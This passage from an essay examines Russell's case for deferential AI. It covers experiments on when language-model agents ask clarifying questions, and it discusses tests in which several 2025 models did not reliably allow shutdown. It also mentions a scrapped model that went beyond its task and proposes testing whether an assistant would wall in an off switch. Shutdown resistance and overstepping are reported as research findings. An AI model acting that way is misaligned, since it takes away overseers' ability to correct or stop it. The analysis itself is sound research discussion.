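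The other test used factual questions with several possible meanings. Ordinary language-model agents, with no explicit calculation, rarely asked for clarification and gave less accurate answers. More reasoning didn't help. GPT-5.4-mini hardly asked at all when its reasoning effort was set above low, and other models showed similar trends. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that the models use the extra reasoning to write a better answer rather than to consider whether to ask.

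Guessing is sometimes better than asking. Suppose a request has two equally likely meanings, the right answer is worth 1 to Harriet, and answering a question or making a correction takes 0.1 off that. If Robbie gets only one attempt, guessing is worth 0.5 and asking first is worth 0.9. If she can correct a wrong guess, guessing is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95, so Robbie should guess. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let simulated users correct the answers, REVOIR needed fewer questions and corrections in total, while all the other methods needed more.

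These tests used simulated users and mostly small models, so they don't show how often the strongest assistants ask real people. They do suggest that ordinary agents ask or guess out of habit and adjust poorly to how much an answer would help. A wrong guess in conversation usually wastes a minute, but an agent that deletes the wrong files may not get a correction in time.

An assistant can also leave decisions to people without working out what they want. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes a coding assistant that writes only the code that is easy to predict and stops when it becomes uncertain what comes next. The programmer then makes the choices that matter. This resembles Russell's point that a robot ignorant of people's preferences can still help by giving them more options. The method works best when the predictable code is harmless, since predictable code can still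 contain a common mistake.

### Shutdown tests and two readings of the evidence

Researchers have tested whether language models let people switch them off, as the machines in Russell's theory do. According to Benavoli and colleagues, Schlatter and colleagues found that several leading models of 2025 did not reliably follow instructions to allow a shutdown, and that compliance depended partly on where the instruction appeared in the prompt.

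These tests bear on Russell's case only indirectly, because nobody built the models on his principles. None of them had satisfying human preferences as its only objective, or kept probabilities for what those preferences might be. The tests therefore don't show whether a machine built that way would accept being switched off. They do count against the hope that ordinary training and a clear instruction are enough to make a machine accept it.

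An optimist could still say that present methods already approximate deference, since raters can reward a model for checking before it does something drastic, and developers can train it to stop when told. AssistanceZero gives this view some support. Laidlaw and colleagues turned off AssistanceZero's search after training, and it helped just as much. The network had learned to respond to what the builder did without planning over beliefs. If a network can learn that behaviour from an assistance game, it might learn something similar from ratings.

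Trained deference would have an advantage over the deference Russell describes. His robot, Robbie, defers only while it expects to learn something from Harriet's decision, so MIRI expects it to stop deferring once it has learned enough. A trained habit of stopping when told doesn't depend on what the machine expects to learn, so more knowledge need not weaken it. In this respect, developers who train models to accept shutdown are closer to Soares and Thornley than to Russell.

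The less flattering reading is that RLHF is still the standard model, with a better proxy objective. The training algorithm treats the reward model as a fixed objective, and the reward model covers what raters noticed when they compared replies. A language model that scores well has learned what people approve of, which includes much deference, but it has no reason to defer where the ratings did not reward deference. This would explain why models get worse when they train too long against the same reward model. It also fits OpenAI's tests of the model it scrapped in September 2026, which was more likely than its predecessors to go beyond its task.

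The second reading describes the training more accurately. The optimist is right about much of the resulting behaviour, and for everyday requests it may not matter whether an assistant defers from habit or from uncertainty. The difference should appear when the value of consulting people changes. A machine that defers for Russell's reason will consult them more when their answer could prevent a serious mistake, and less when they can easily correct a mistake afterwards. In the experiments with corrections, REVOIR adjusted in this way, unlike the ordinary agents.

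Nobody can yet say the same about shutdown, because the Minecraft game has no off switch. Adding one would allow a fairly direct test. Early in a build, when the assistant knows little about the house, it should leave the switch alone. Near the end, it may be almost sure of the plan while the builder still sometimes presses the switch by mistake. If the assistant then walls the switch in, that would be the first small example supporting MIRI's argument.
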